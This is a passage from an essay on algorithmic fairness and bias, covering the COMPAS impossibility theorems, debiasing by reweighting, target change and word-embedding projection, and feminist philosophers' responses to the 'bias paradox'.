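The fairness theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of the program answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates.

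The proof uses an identity with four quantities. The base rate, p, is the proportion of a group who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the program flags as high-risk, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of reoffenders whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of flagged people who do reoffend. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

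Suppose a program has a PPV and TPR of 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people reoffend. The program flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 5%. An engineer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% while still catching 80% of its reoffenders. The program would then flag 160 non-reoffenders and 160 reoffenders, so only half the people it flagged in that group would reoffend.

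In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, the program flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants (the false positive rates). Among those who did, it flagged 72% and 52%. About 62% of its flags were therefore right for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close to equal. The difference in false positive rates could still matter a great deal. If a high-risk rating added 100 days to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 22 days more on average than white defendants who would not have. Chouldechova found that the difference in false positive rates persisted among people facing only minor charges who had few previous offences.

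*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about three conditions on scores that express probabilities. Calibration requires that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

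Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending, x the average score of its reoffenders, and y the average score of its non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in two groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The calculation doesn't depend on who or what produced the scores, so judges who estimate risks without a computer face the same conflict between calibration and equal average scores.

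For yes-or-no ratings, the conflict also disappears if every flag is right, because both false positive rates are then zero. It shrinks as base rates approach each other. With base rates of 50% and 45% and the other figures as before, the false positive rates are 20% and about 16%. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers who tolerated small differences found many models that were approximately fair by measures that conflict in theory. The conflict is harder to avoid when base rates are far apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, where no single threshold closes the gap in error rates. Setting a different threshold for each group can close it, but two people with the same score may then receive different treatment. Removing information about the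 group does not help much either. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when base rates differ, removing that information both overall and within each outcome class leaves nothing to predict with.

A group's base rate can depend on how the outcome is measured. Reoffending in these studies means a new arrest, so uneven policing could produce different recorded rates in two groups that behave alike. Base rates may also shift if people change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this possibility and concludes that avoiding the statistical conflict does not remove the underlying trade-offs. Which inequality to accept is an ethical question, and Holm, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in context*, argue that the answer varies with the decision.

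### The charge of equivocation

Every learning system must have a bias in Mitchell's sense, a preference among generalisations, but it doesn't follow that every learning system must be somewhat sexist. People who complain of sexism mean a different kind of bias, the unjust treatment of women. The oatmeal program has an inductive bias but treats nobody unjustly. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) separates the two meanings for this reason. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) adds that a bias introduced while building a model may or may not make the finished model discriminate, and sometimes it makes the model fairer.

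The reasoning also confuses the claim that some bias is necessary with the claim that a specific bias is necessary, a distinction Waters and Honenberger stress. Everyone has to live somewhere, but it does not follow that anyone has to live in Paris. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused David Hume of a similar mistake in arguing about induction. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but these inferences need not all share the same one.

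The fairness theorems are closer to the social meaning of bias, since they concern groups of people, but they do not make any particular unfairness unavoidable either. A hiring program's recommendations might be right less often for women than for men, and it might also miss a larger share of the suitable women and recommend a larger share of the unsuitable ones. Conflict between these three measures does not excuse the program, because it does worse for women on all of them.

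*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) tries to derive group differences more directly from the limits of learning. One theorem covers tasks in which outcomes are inherently harder to predict for some people. Suppose no method can get below 20% error for a tenth of the population, while 5% is possible for everyone else. The lowest possible overall error is 6.5%, but a system with equal error rates must have at least 20% error for everyone. A similar limit applies when the engineer's chosen type of model cannot represent the patterns in one group, although a richer model could remove that limit.

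Than's theorem about learning from limited data is less convincing as a proof of unfairness. It is a worst-case result that puts a lower bound of 1/4 on the expected ratio between two groups' errors, which allows a ratio of 1, meaning equal errors. None of the theorems identifies which group is harder to predict, so they do not imply that women or Black people must fare worse. Than also warns against concluding from them that efforts at fairness are futile.

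### Who makes the choice

Defenders of the argument from situated knowledge can accept all this and still use the theorems. Data alone do not determine how to generalise, so somebody has to choose. Social theory can explain who usually chooses and which assumptions they are likely to find obvious. The theorems cannot show that a system is sexist, but they do refute the defence that it merely follows the data.

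Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* develops this reply using feminist philosophy of science. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that the criteria engineers might hope to rely on as purely scientific, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories, compete with other criteria. The reasons for preferring one in a particular case are often partly social. For example, American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the trials had not taken account of differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, research on driving found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. A single dose is simpler than two, but it suited men because researchers had treated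 the male body as the standard case.

The Ambien case does not quite establish Johnson's strong conclusion that values are part of the operation of algorithms that make decisions about people. The dose was wrong by an ordinary medical standard, and researchers could have found that out by measuring the drug in women's blood the next morning. Their assumptions about whose body was typical may explain why the check came so late.

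Johnson's argument works better for decisions about how to weigh mistakes against each other. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, and doctors treat everyone above a threshold. If treating a healthy person is as bad as missing a sick one, a threshold of 50% minimises the expected harm. If missing a sick person is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10%. However many patient records we have, we can't learn from them how much worse one mistake is than the other. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, and it arises wherever people act on uncertain predictions.

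Engineers can settle many other choices by testing. They hold back part of the data, try several models on it and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. With enough data, this reliably finds a model close to the best of those they tried, and the choice need not depend on anyone's politics. But the held-back data come from the same source as the rest, so the test cannot detect an error shared by all the data. The payroll model that predicted lower pay for women would pass a test on further records from the same payroll. Harding made the same criticism of repeated experiments.

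The payroll model can make sexist predictions even if its programmer isn't sexist. It is built on the assumption that new cases will resemble old ones, so when the old cases record an injustice, its predictions will reflect it. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Johnson argues that social biases can emerge in this way from seemingly innocuous patterns of information processing, which makes them hard to notice.

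Critics therefore have to show case by case that an inductive bias reflects its makers' social position, just as they do for an item of data. This is fairly easy for the payroll model, where the company assumed current pay was a good guide to future offers and the women on the payroll could have told the company this was wrong. It would be much harder to show for an engineer's choice between two kinds of curve to fit to the same temperature readings.

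## What debiasing changes: one reference standard for another

A company that decides its payroll model treats women unfairly may try to debias it. According to the fourth step of the argument from situated knowledge, the company will only replace one standard with another. Whether this claim is right depends partly on how the company debiases the model. Engineers can change how much each example counts, what a model predicts, or how it represents what it makes predictions about.

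### Reweighting the sample

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that look for disease in medical scans. It can test them on its past scans, 80% of which come from patients in group A and 20% from group B. The surrounding city is 60% group A and 40% group B. Model 1 is wrong on 5% of group A's scans and 15% of group B's. Model 2 is wrong on 8% of scans from each group.

On the hospital's scans, Model 1's error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%, and Model 2's is 8%. To make the scans represent the city, an analyst can weight each one by its group's share in the city divided by its group's share in the sample. The weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for group A and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for group B. Model 1's error rate becomes 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%, while Model 2's stays at 8%. Model 1 is therefore more accurate than Model 2 on the hospital's mix of patients and less accurate on the city's, although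 neither the programs nor the scans have changed. The two programs tie when group A makes up 70% of the patients.

The analyst needs to know each patient's group and the target shares. A census can supply the city's proportions, but somebody at the hospital has to decide that the city is the right target. If the program will read only this hospital's scans, and the mix of patients stays the same, Model 1 will make about 70 mistakes per thousand scans and Model 2 about 80. That favors Model 1, unless group B is underrepresented because its members struggle to get appointments and the hospital plans to change that. Someone who cares most about the worse-served group could ignore both averages and compare the models' error rates for that group, 15% and 8%. Developers can also deliberately overrepresent a group relative to its share of the population, a practice that radiologists have debated.

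Reweighting can't supply information that the scans lack. If people in group B come to the hospital only when they are very ill, counting their scans twice adds no information about milder cases. The weighted average is also less certain, because 1,000 scans with these weights give roughly the precision of 800 scans drawn at random from the city. Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. If doctors have missed the disease more often in group B, it doubles the influence of those mistakes.

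### Two assumptions about the records

People often rely on unstated assumptions when deciding whether to trust such records. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish between the qualities on which someone would like to base a decision (the construct space) and the measurements that person has (the observed space). A college might want to admit applicants with grit, but it has only their answers to a questionnaire about grit. An employer who wants to know how well applicants understand a job may have to go by their years of experience. Nobody can observe the constructs directly, so any claim that a decision is fair needs an assumption about how the measurements relate to them.

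Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that measured differences between people closely match the real ones. On this view, measurements with random noise can still be usable, because standard statistical methods can learn from noisy data. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups are about the same in the quality that matters, so a gap between their measurements does not reflect a real difference. As an example, the paper cites research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students, which casts doubt on how well the scores measure those students' ability.

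The assumptions lead to different corrections. Suppose group A averages 600 on an admissions test and group B averages 560, with the scores equally spread out in both groups. A college that treats the scores as accurate might admit everyone above 640. A college that assumes the groups are equally able would conclude that the test underestimates members of group B by 40 points, and would admit them above 600. The second college accepts the same proportion of each group. If the gap reflects a real difference in preparation, it turns away some applicants from group A who are better prepared than some it admits from group B. The first college turns away applicants from group B who are as able as some it admits from group A if the gap comes from the test. Friedler and colleagues prove more generally that giving groups similar outcomes guarantees that a decision does not discriminate between them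 if the groups are alike, but can discriminate against the better-performing group if they are not.

People often describe such disputes as a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the real disagreement is about the assumptions. The second college could say it treats similar individuals alike, since it considers a 600 from group B as good as a 640 from group A.

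"We're all equal" can be a factual claim or a moral one. A college might believe that the groups are equally able, or it might accept that they differ but treat them as equal because it blames the difference on things the applicants could not control, such as the quality of their schools. Friedler and colleagues treat these as one assumption because the mathematics is the same, but research on test questions could refute only the factual one. A college that makes the moral claim can accept that group A's applicants know more algebra and still refuse to count the difference against group B.

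The right assumption can also depend on what the college is trying to measure. Someone might think that two groups have the same potential at birth but differ in how ready they are for a physics course next autumn. The test can also exaggerate a real difference. If 15 of the 40 points were real and 25 came from the questions, both colleges would be using the wrong threshold.

### Changing the target

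American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of them using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for enrolment and asked doctors to consider enrolling the others above the 55th percentile.

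The program predicted each patient's medical costs without using race. Measured against costs, it showed little bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poorer access to care, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Because of the gap, even a program that predicted costs perfectly would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

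The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest in a part of the data not used for training.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of avoidable costs | Top 3%'s share of chronic conditions |
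| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. Each model did best on its own target, so the new model was worse at finding the most expensive patients. The larger increase in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation with the original program. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It did not bring in sick white patients from below the threshold, so it measures the gap in health between the groups and doesn't predict what a new target would do.

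The manufacturer had chosen to predict cost, like most of its industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This choice made some sense, since the extra care was partly meant to save money. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together they tried replacing the target with a combination of health and cost, without changing the rest of the model. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the original target. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

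Counting chronic conditions is not a perfect measure of health either. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it can miss undiagnosed conditions, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and these measures also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The finding is therefore unlikely to depend on how they counted conditions. Choosing between conditions and avoidable costs is harder. Extra care works mainly by preventing emergencies, which supports using avoidable costs, but it prevents them by managing chronic conditions, so there is also a case for counting conditions.

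This correction was persuasive partly because few people object to giving extra care to the sickest patients. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of critiques of fairness research, reports Green and Hu's argument that every measure of fairness involves value judgments about a system's purpose and what people are entitled to. Green and Hu also worry that a program like COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, could lead judges to treat keeping people locked up as the main goal of sentencing. Predicting a better target would make COMPAS more accurate but would not answer that objection.

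### Changing the representation

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors can capture relationships. For instance, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that an embedding trained on Google News articles also produced the analogy in their title. They worried that a search engine using the embedding might rank a student named John above one named Mary in a search for computer science students, even if their web pages were identical except for the names.

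To remove such associations, the researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the main direction in which the members of each pair differ. They called this direction g. For any word that should be neutral, with vector w, they subtracted the part of the vector that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

The number w·g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. In a simplified embedding with two coordinates, g might be (1, 0) and "nurse" might be (0.6, 0.8). Then w·g is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which has no gender component. The researchers then rescaled each vector to its original length of 1, which gives (0, 1) in this example. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. This removes a real difference in English usage, because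 people speak of grandfathering a regulation but not of grandmothering one.

Applying the subtraction to every word would also remove much of the difference between "mother" and "father", so the researchers needed a list of words that could keep their gender. They searched a vocabulary of 26,377 words for those whose dictionary definitions contained terms such as "female" or "brother", then picked out by hand the 218 they considered clearly gendered. A classifier trained on these words extended the list to 6,449 in the full vocabulary of three million. They treated all other words as neutral. "Beard", "estrogen" and "handyman" kept their gender, while "rabbi" and words for clothing did not. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is subjective and should ideally vary with the application. They had web search in mind, so they treated a word as neutral when in doubt.

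The researchers chose the standard that a neutral word should be equally close to both words in any gendered pair. They also asked American crowd workers to judge the results. Before debiasing, most workers considered 19% of the 150 strongest "she–he" analogies stereotypical, and afterwards 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the new one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

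Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 2,500 most female-leaning and 2,500 most male-leaning words in the original embedding and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Using the debiased vectors, the classifier correctly identified the original lean of 88.9% of the other 4,000 words, compared with 98.3% using the original vectors and 50% by guessing. With another debiasing method, which kept gender separate during training, the figure was 96.5%. In both debiased embeddings, women's names also remained more closely associated with family, and men's with careers.

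The subtraction had worked as intended, since the neutral words no longer had any component along g. Gonen and Goldberg used a different standard, under which nobody should be able to infer a word's former lean from its neighbours. Their practical concern was that a program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés without ever using "he" or "she". Their test shows that a program could recover the information, though not how often real programs do. The standard is also demanding. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, there are good reasons unrelated to gender for them to be close together. An engineer might have to separate them anyway to stop anyone from inferring one word's lean from the other.

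### Accuracy about the world as it is

Even a method that removed all the associations would have a drawback. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) distinguish between descriptive accuracy, which here means reflecting how people actually use language, and normative correctness, which means reflecting how they ought to use it. An embedding that captures the sexism in news articles is descriptively accurate and, for that reason, normatively incorrect. Leaving it alone risks spreading the sexism, but changing it loses information, including information useful for studying and fighting sexism. Deery and Bailey compare a debiased model to an imaginary camera that blurs out immoral acts, which would hide evidence the police need when somebody robs a shop.

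The right choice depends on the use. A speech recogniser should transcribe a sexist remark exactly as spoken, but a chatbot should not give the same remark as an answer to a question about marriage. Deery and Bailey therefore generally prefer to control a system's outputs rather than change the underlying model. This makes the dilemma less severe, because a research team can keep the original embedding to study sexism in the news while a search engine uses a corrected copy. The dilemma remains when one output has to serve both purposes. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show more women. People who saw the new results were less likely to get the impression that only men run companies, but also less likely to notice how few women do.

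The dilemma also does not arise for every biased output. Deery and Bailey give the example of Google Translate, which translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and then back into English with "She is a nurse" as the second sentence. Turkish pronouns do not indicate gender, but the word "brother" shows that the nurse is a man. The stereotype made the translation worse, so correcting it would not reduce accuracy. Bad samples are another exception, since a model trained on writing from too few groups misrepresents how people in general use language.

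Corrections can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Stranisci and Hardmeier found filters that left vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

### Removing an error and replacing a standard

If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, its owner can correct it by subtracting two kilograms from every reading. This doesn't replace one bias with another. The kilogram is a human convention, but the owner was already using it, and the correction doesn't change it. Although every correction uses a standard, the fourth step of the argument applies only to corrections that introduce a new one.

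A correction removes an error if the old result was wrong by a standard its users already accepted. It replaces a standard if the old result was right by the accepted standard and somebody now judges it by a different one. If the hospital had always wanted to know how often each program would be wrong across the city, then its own mix of scans was a bad sample and reweighting removed an error. If it had wanted to know about its own patients and then decided it should serve the whole city, it replaced its standard. The weights are 0.75 and 2 in both cases, so the arithmetic does not show which has happened.

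The health care program is mainly a case of removing a bias, because its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and cost was a poor measure of need for Black patients. Someone who thought the extra care existed only to save money could call the new target a replacement, but would then have to state that view openly and defend leaving sicker patients without help. Choosing between chronic conditions and avoidable costs as the target still involves a judgment about what the extra care should achieve.

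Debiasing a word embedding is closer to replacing one reference standard with another than to correcting an error, since the original embedding was a fairly accurate record of how journalists wrote. But this depends on how the embedding is used. If a search engine ranks John's page above Mary's when the pages are otherwise identical, the ranking is wrong by the search engine's own standard of relevance, because a student's name has no bearing on whether she studies computer science, and changing it corrects an error. Deciding that "handyman" may keep its gender and "rabbi" may not, however, is a judgment about how words ought to relate to one another.

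Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of correction is being made. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers programs that predict reoffending from arrest records. Suppose police rearrest 30% of released offenders in one group and 20% in another. If both groups reoffend equally often and the police watch the first more closely, lowering the first group's scores removes an error. If the first group does reoffend more often, lowering its scores makes the predictions less accurate, though someone might still defend the change on moral grounds. The arrest records are consistent with both explanations, and usually nobody can measure the true rates. Anyone who corrects the scores therefore has to make one of the two assumptions that Friedler and colleagues describe, or one in between.

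In practice, the company that sells the program often makes this choice. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Balayn and Gürses object to European policies that rely on debiasing, partly because, they argue, such policies let service providers decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. Outsiders can sometimes correct a company's choice, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health care program. But they had the program's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, and independent researchers can rarely get all of these for a commercial product.

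## The bias paradox: criticising some biases when none can be escaped

If every judgment comes from some position, it is hard to see how anyone could tell which of two assumptions about arrest records is better. Feminist philosophers faced this problem decades ago over their own criticism of science.

As more women entered universities in the 1980s, feminist historians, economists and biologists showed how male dominance had distorted work in their fields. Meanwhile, feminist philosophers attacked the ideal of impartiality, which they thought nobody could meet. The philosopher Louise Antony noticed that this attack undermines the complaint about distortion, and in 1993 she named the problem the bias paradox. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, restates it by asking what basis there is for objecting to men's partiality if impartiality is an objectionable ideal. Feminists could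 still fault men for not admitting that they had a point of view, but it is harder to call that point of view distorted if nobody has an undistorted one to compare it with.

Antony uses the paradox to test theories of objectivity. An acceptable theory must fit the fact that every knower is located somewhere and still allow people to criticise harmful biases. In *The bias paradox* (2004), the philosopher Deborah Heikes argues that the problem arises for any theory of knowledge that rejects absolute objectivity, feminist or not. It therefore also arises for people who believe that every dataset reflects a position but still want to call some datasets worse than others.

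### The conflict inside Harding's theory

Kristina Rolin's *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006) describes the tension between Harding's claim that all knowledge is situated and her claim that unprivileged social positions are likely to produce "less partial and less distorted" perspectives. Ranking perspectives seems to require a standard of impartiality, and if all knowledge is situated, there seems to be no such standard. Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets the argument out in premises:

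1. All knowledge is situated.
2. Some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
3. If some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others, then not all knowledge is situated.

Together these premises imply that all knowledge is situated and that some is not. But the third premise is easy to doubt. Every flat map of the world distorts something, yet a map that shows Greenland as large as Africa distorts area more than one that correctly shows it at a fourteenth of Africa's size.

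Engqvist also gives a version of the paradox that this reply does not answer. Its third premise is that if all knowledge is situated, nobody can *know* which standpoints are less distorted. People can compare the two maps because surveyors have measured Greenland, but it is less obvious what could provide a similar check in a dispute about sexism. In this version, the standpoint theorist makes a claim that, on her own view, nobody could know to be true, though she does not strictly contradict herself.

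An analogy from Harding, quoted in Michaelian's *Privileged Standpoints/Reliable Processes* (2008), suggests a way out of the paradox. A stick in a pond looks bent. Someone who walks to another spot sees it as straight, and optics explains why it looked bent before. Both views are from particular positions, but she trusts the later one because optics accounts for both appearances, and she could also pull the stick out of the water. Answers to the paradox can be compared by what they offer, in place of optics, as a reason to trust one position over another.

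### Antony on biases in the wrong setting

Antony argues that biases are bad when they operate in the wrong setting. A magician can use a bent coin to entertain an audience, but betting with it against people who think it is fair is cheating. She extends this to the assumptions people use in thinking. Like the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, she holds that people need biases, such as a preference for simple explanations, to learn anything at all, as Mitchell argued programs do. Someone who managed to stick to "just the facts" would therefore know less than everyone else.

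*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) gives the example of human vision, which works as if light came from above, so people see a bump or a hollow in a flat circle with the right shading. This assumption works well outdoors, where the sun is overhead, but misleads people when they look at a printed page. An animal on the sea floor, lit from below, would need the opposite assumption.

Antony thinks some social prejudice arises in the same way. People accept that "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do, because they think of ticks as sharing a hidden nature that makes them all potential carriers. This way of thinking is fairly useful for ticks, but when people apply it to an unfamiliar religion or ethnic group, they judge all its members by the conduct of a few. Antony's example is white Americans' hostility to Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

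Whether a bias misleads people in a given setting is an empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Antony proposed in her 1993 essay that researchers study which biases are fruitful and which mislead, and reform scientific practice accordingly. These researchers would be using science to correct science while having biases of their own, but this is less circular when their predictions can turn out to be wrong. For example, an employer who expects women to be worse at a job can test that by hiring some and measuring their work.

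The proposal has more trouble with true claims. Antony considers "women want to be mothers" as an explanation for why Harvard has so few women scientists. She accepts that polls support the statement, but thinks it is true only because injustice has shaped women's choices. As an explanation, it also suggests that the preference is fixed by nature and draws attention away from careers that force women, but not men, to choose between work and family. Researchers could test whether different working conditions would change what women choose, but their results would not establish that the present conditions are unjust. The payroll model, which was accurate about what women earned, raised the same problem. Antony's proposal therefore needs a theory of justice as well as research on which biases mislead, and she ends her lecture by calling for democracy and distributive justice.

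Antony reserves the word "objectivity" for how little inquirers want a particular result. Tobacco companies, for example, should not fund research on smoking. Success or failure in the world constrains a preference for simplicity, but not a wish for a certain conclusion. Feminists who study discrimination usually have a stake in the result too. Antony's remedy is to have people with many different interests do research, so that no group with a common interest controls it.

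### Longino and Rolin on answering critics

The philosopher Helen Longino also wants diversity, but of beliefs and values, because, she argues, evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year. Sixteenth-century astronomers observed no shift. Some took this as evidence that the Earth stands still, and others that the stars are very far away. Values can influence which assumption a scientist finds natural, and people rarely notice an assumption that agrees with their own values.

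Longino therefore judges the objectivity of research communities and doesn't require individual researchers to be unbiased. Rolin explains in the handbook chapter *Philosophy of Science* that a community is objective to the degree that it meets four conditions. It has public places for criticism, it changes its views in response, its members share some standards for judging claims, and they treat one another as intellectual equals except where their expertise differs. On this account, the problem with the story of man the hunter was that the people likely to question it were absent or lacked the standing to be heard.

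Longino's four conditions avoid a difficulty she finds in standpoint theory, because they do not depend on choosing one group to believe. To show that workers or women see society better, a standpoint theorist needs an account of how society works, and the groups disagree about that. Longino thinks standpoint theorists cannot choose between the accounts without arguing in a circle.

Rolin's chapter covers two worries about Longino's answer. Maya Goldenberg and Robyn Bluhm object that it does not help feminist scientists whose communities fall short of the ideal. A lone feminist in a hostile department needs to know whether an assumption is harmful now, and she can learn from Longino's conditions only what kind of department could find out. Daniel Hicks raises the case in which sexists have become a minority and demand a hearing for the sake of greater objectivity. Kristen Intemann, who shares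 this worry, has argued that scientists need not take theories based on sexist or racist values seriously once sustained inquiry has found those values unjustified. This is reasonable, but somebody has to decide when the inquiry has gone on long enough, and groups in power have often decided that too soon.

In her 2006 paper, Rolin applies a similar idea to single claims. People may rely on a belief by default, but if someone challenges it they must defend or change it. A standpoint theorist who says that carers understand households better than the people they care for has to answer objections, but she does not have to prove her claim from a neutral position. Her answers must use assumptions that nobody in the discussion currently disputes, though someone may challenge those later. Rolin says this is not relativism, because a relativist has no duty to respond to objections.

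Engqvist objects that such a justification may have no proper connection to reality, since it depends on which challenges happen to arise. A community of men who all believed that women could not do science might never have that belief challenged. Rolin's answer therefore works only if the right people can object, which Longino's conditions are meant to ensure.

### Engqvist on two kinds of justification

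Engqvist's own solution distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits the person's other beliefs, and objectively justified if this subjective justification also tends to lead to the truth. Social position shapes everyone's experience and therefore what they are subjectively justified in believing, so all knowledge is situated. This is compatible with some positions being better than others, because some people's experience leads them to the truth more reliably.

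In Engqvist's example, a company asks its staff whether skin colour affects a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a wealthy white manager, answers no because he knows nearly everyone at the company and is sure that none of them would treat a candidate unfairly. Henry, a man of colour who cleans the floors and went to a school with barely any trained teachers, answers yes because many people of colour never get the education the job requires. Both answers fit what the men already believe, but only Henry's reasoning leads to the truth. One could object that they understood the question differently, with Magnus thinking about how the company treats candidates and Henry about who gets to be one. Engqvist replies that Magnus's sheltered life made him read the question narrowly.

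This resolves the strict contradiction but leaves the problem of knowing who is right. Readers know that Henry's reasoning is sound because Engqvist says so, whereas Henry and Magnus can each rely only on their own beliefs. They would need evidence, such as records of who gets the necessary education and who gets promoted among people who have it. Engqvist leaves open which groups have the advantage.

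Michaelian's earlier solution has a similar structure. It uses reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a privileged standpoint is one that makes a person's ways of forming beliefs more reliable. We can measure reliability without a neutral observer if the correct answers eventually become known, as when a hospital checks its doctors' diagnoses against later test results. But many disputed claims about society are never settled this way.

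### Bias as error and bias as resource

Feminist philosophers have treated bias both as a cause of mistakes and as a source of ideas. Engqvist adapts a real case to show how social position can affect research. Two scientists want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that males initiate mating, and spends months trying to find out how they can tell when females are ovulating. Josephine, who is fed up with scientists overlooking females, suggests that the females might initiate it, and soon finds that they do.

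Karl's assumption was a bias that led to error, while Josephine's was a resource because it suggested a hypothesis he had not considered. She was no less biased than he was, and her hypothesis would have been the mistaken one if the males had turned out to start it. Karl's worse fault was remaining sure of his hypothesis after months without evidence for it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson builds her answer to the paradox on this kind of fault. She argues that values do no harm in research as long as they do not stop researchers from discovering that the values are mistaken. Suppose women mathematicians test the claim that women can't do mathematics. They take their own competence for granted, but if they publish their calculations, other people can find any errors. Anderson also points out that people who care about a problem often want accurate information about it. Campaigners against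 sexual violence need to know how common it is, but they can also gain from exaggerating it, so public checking is still needed.

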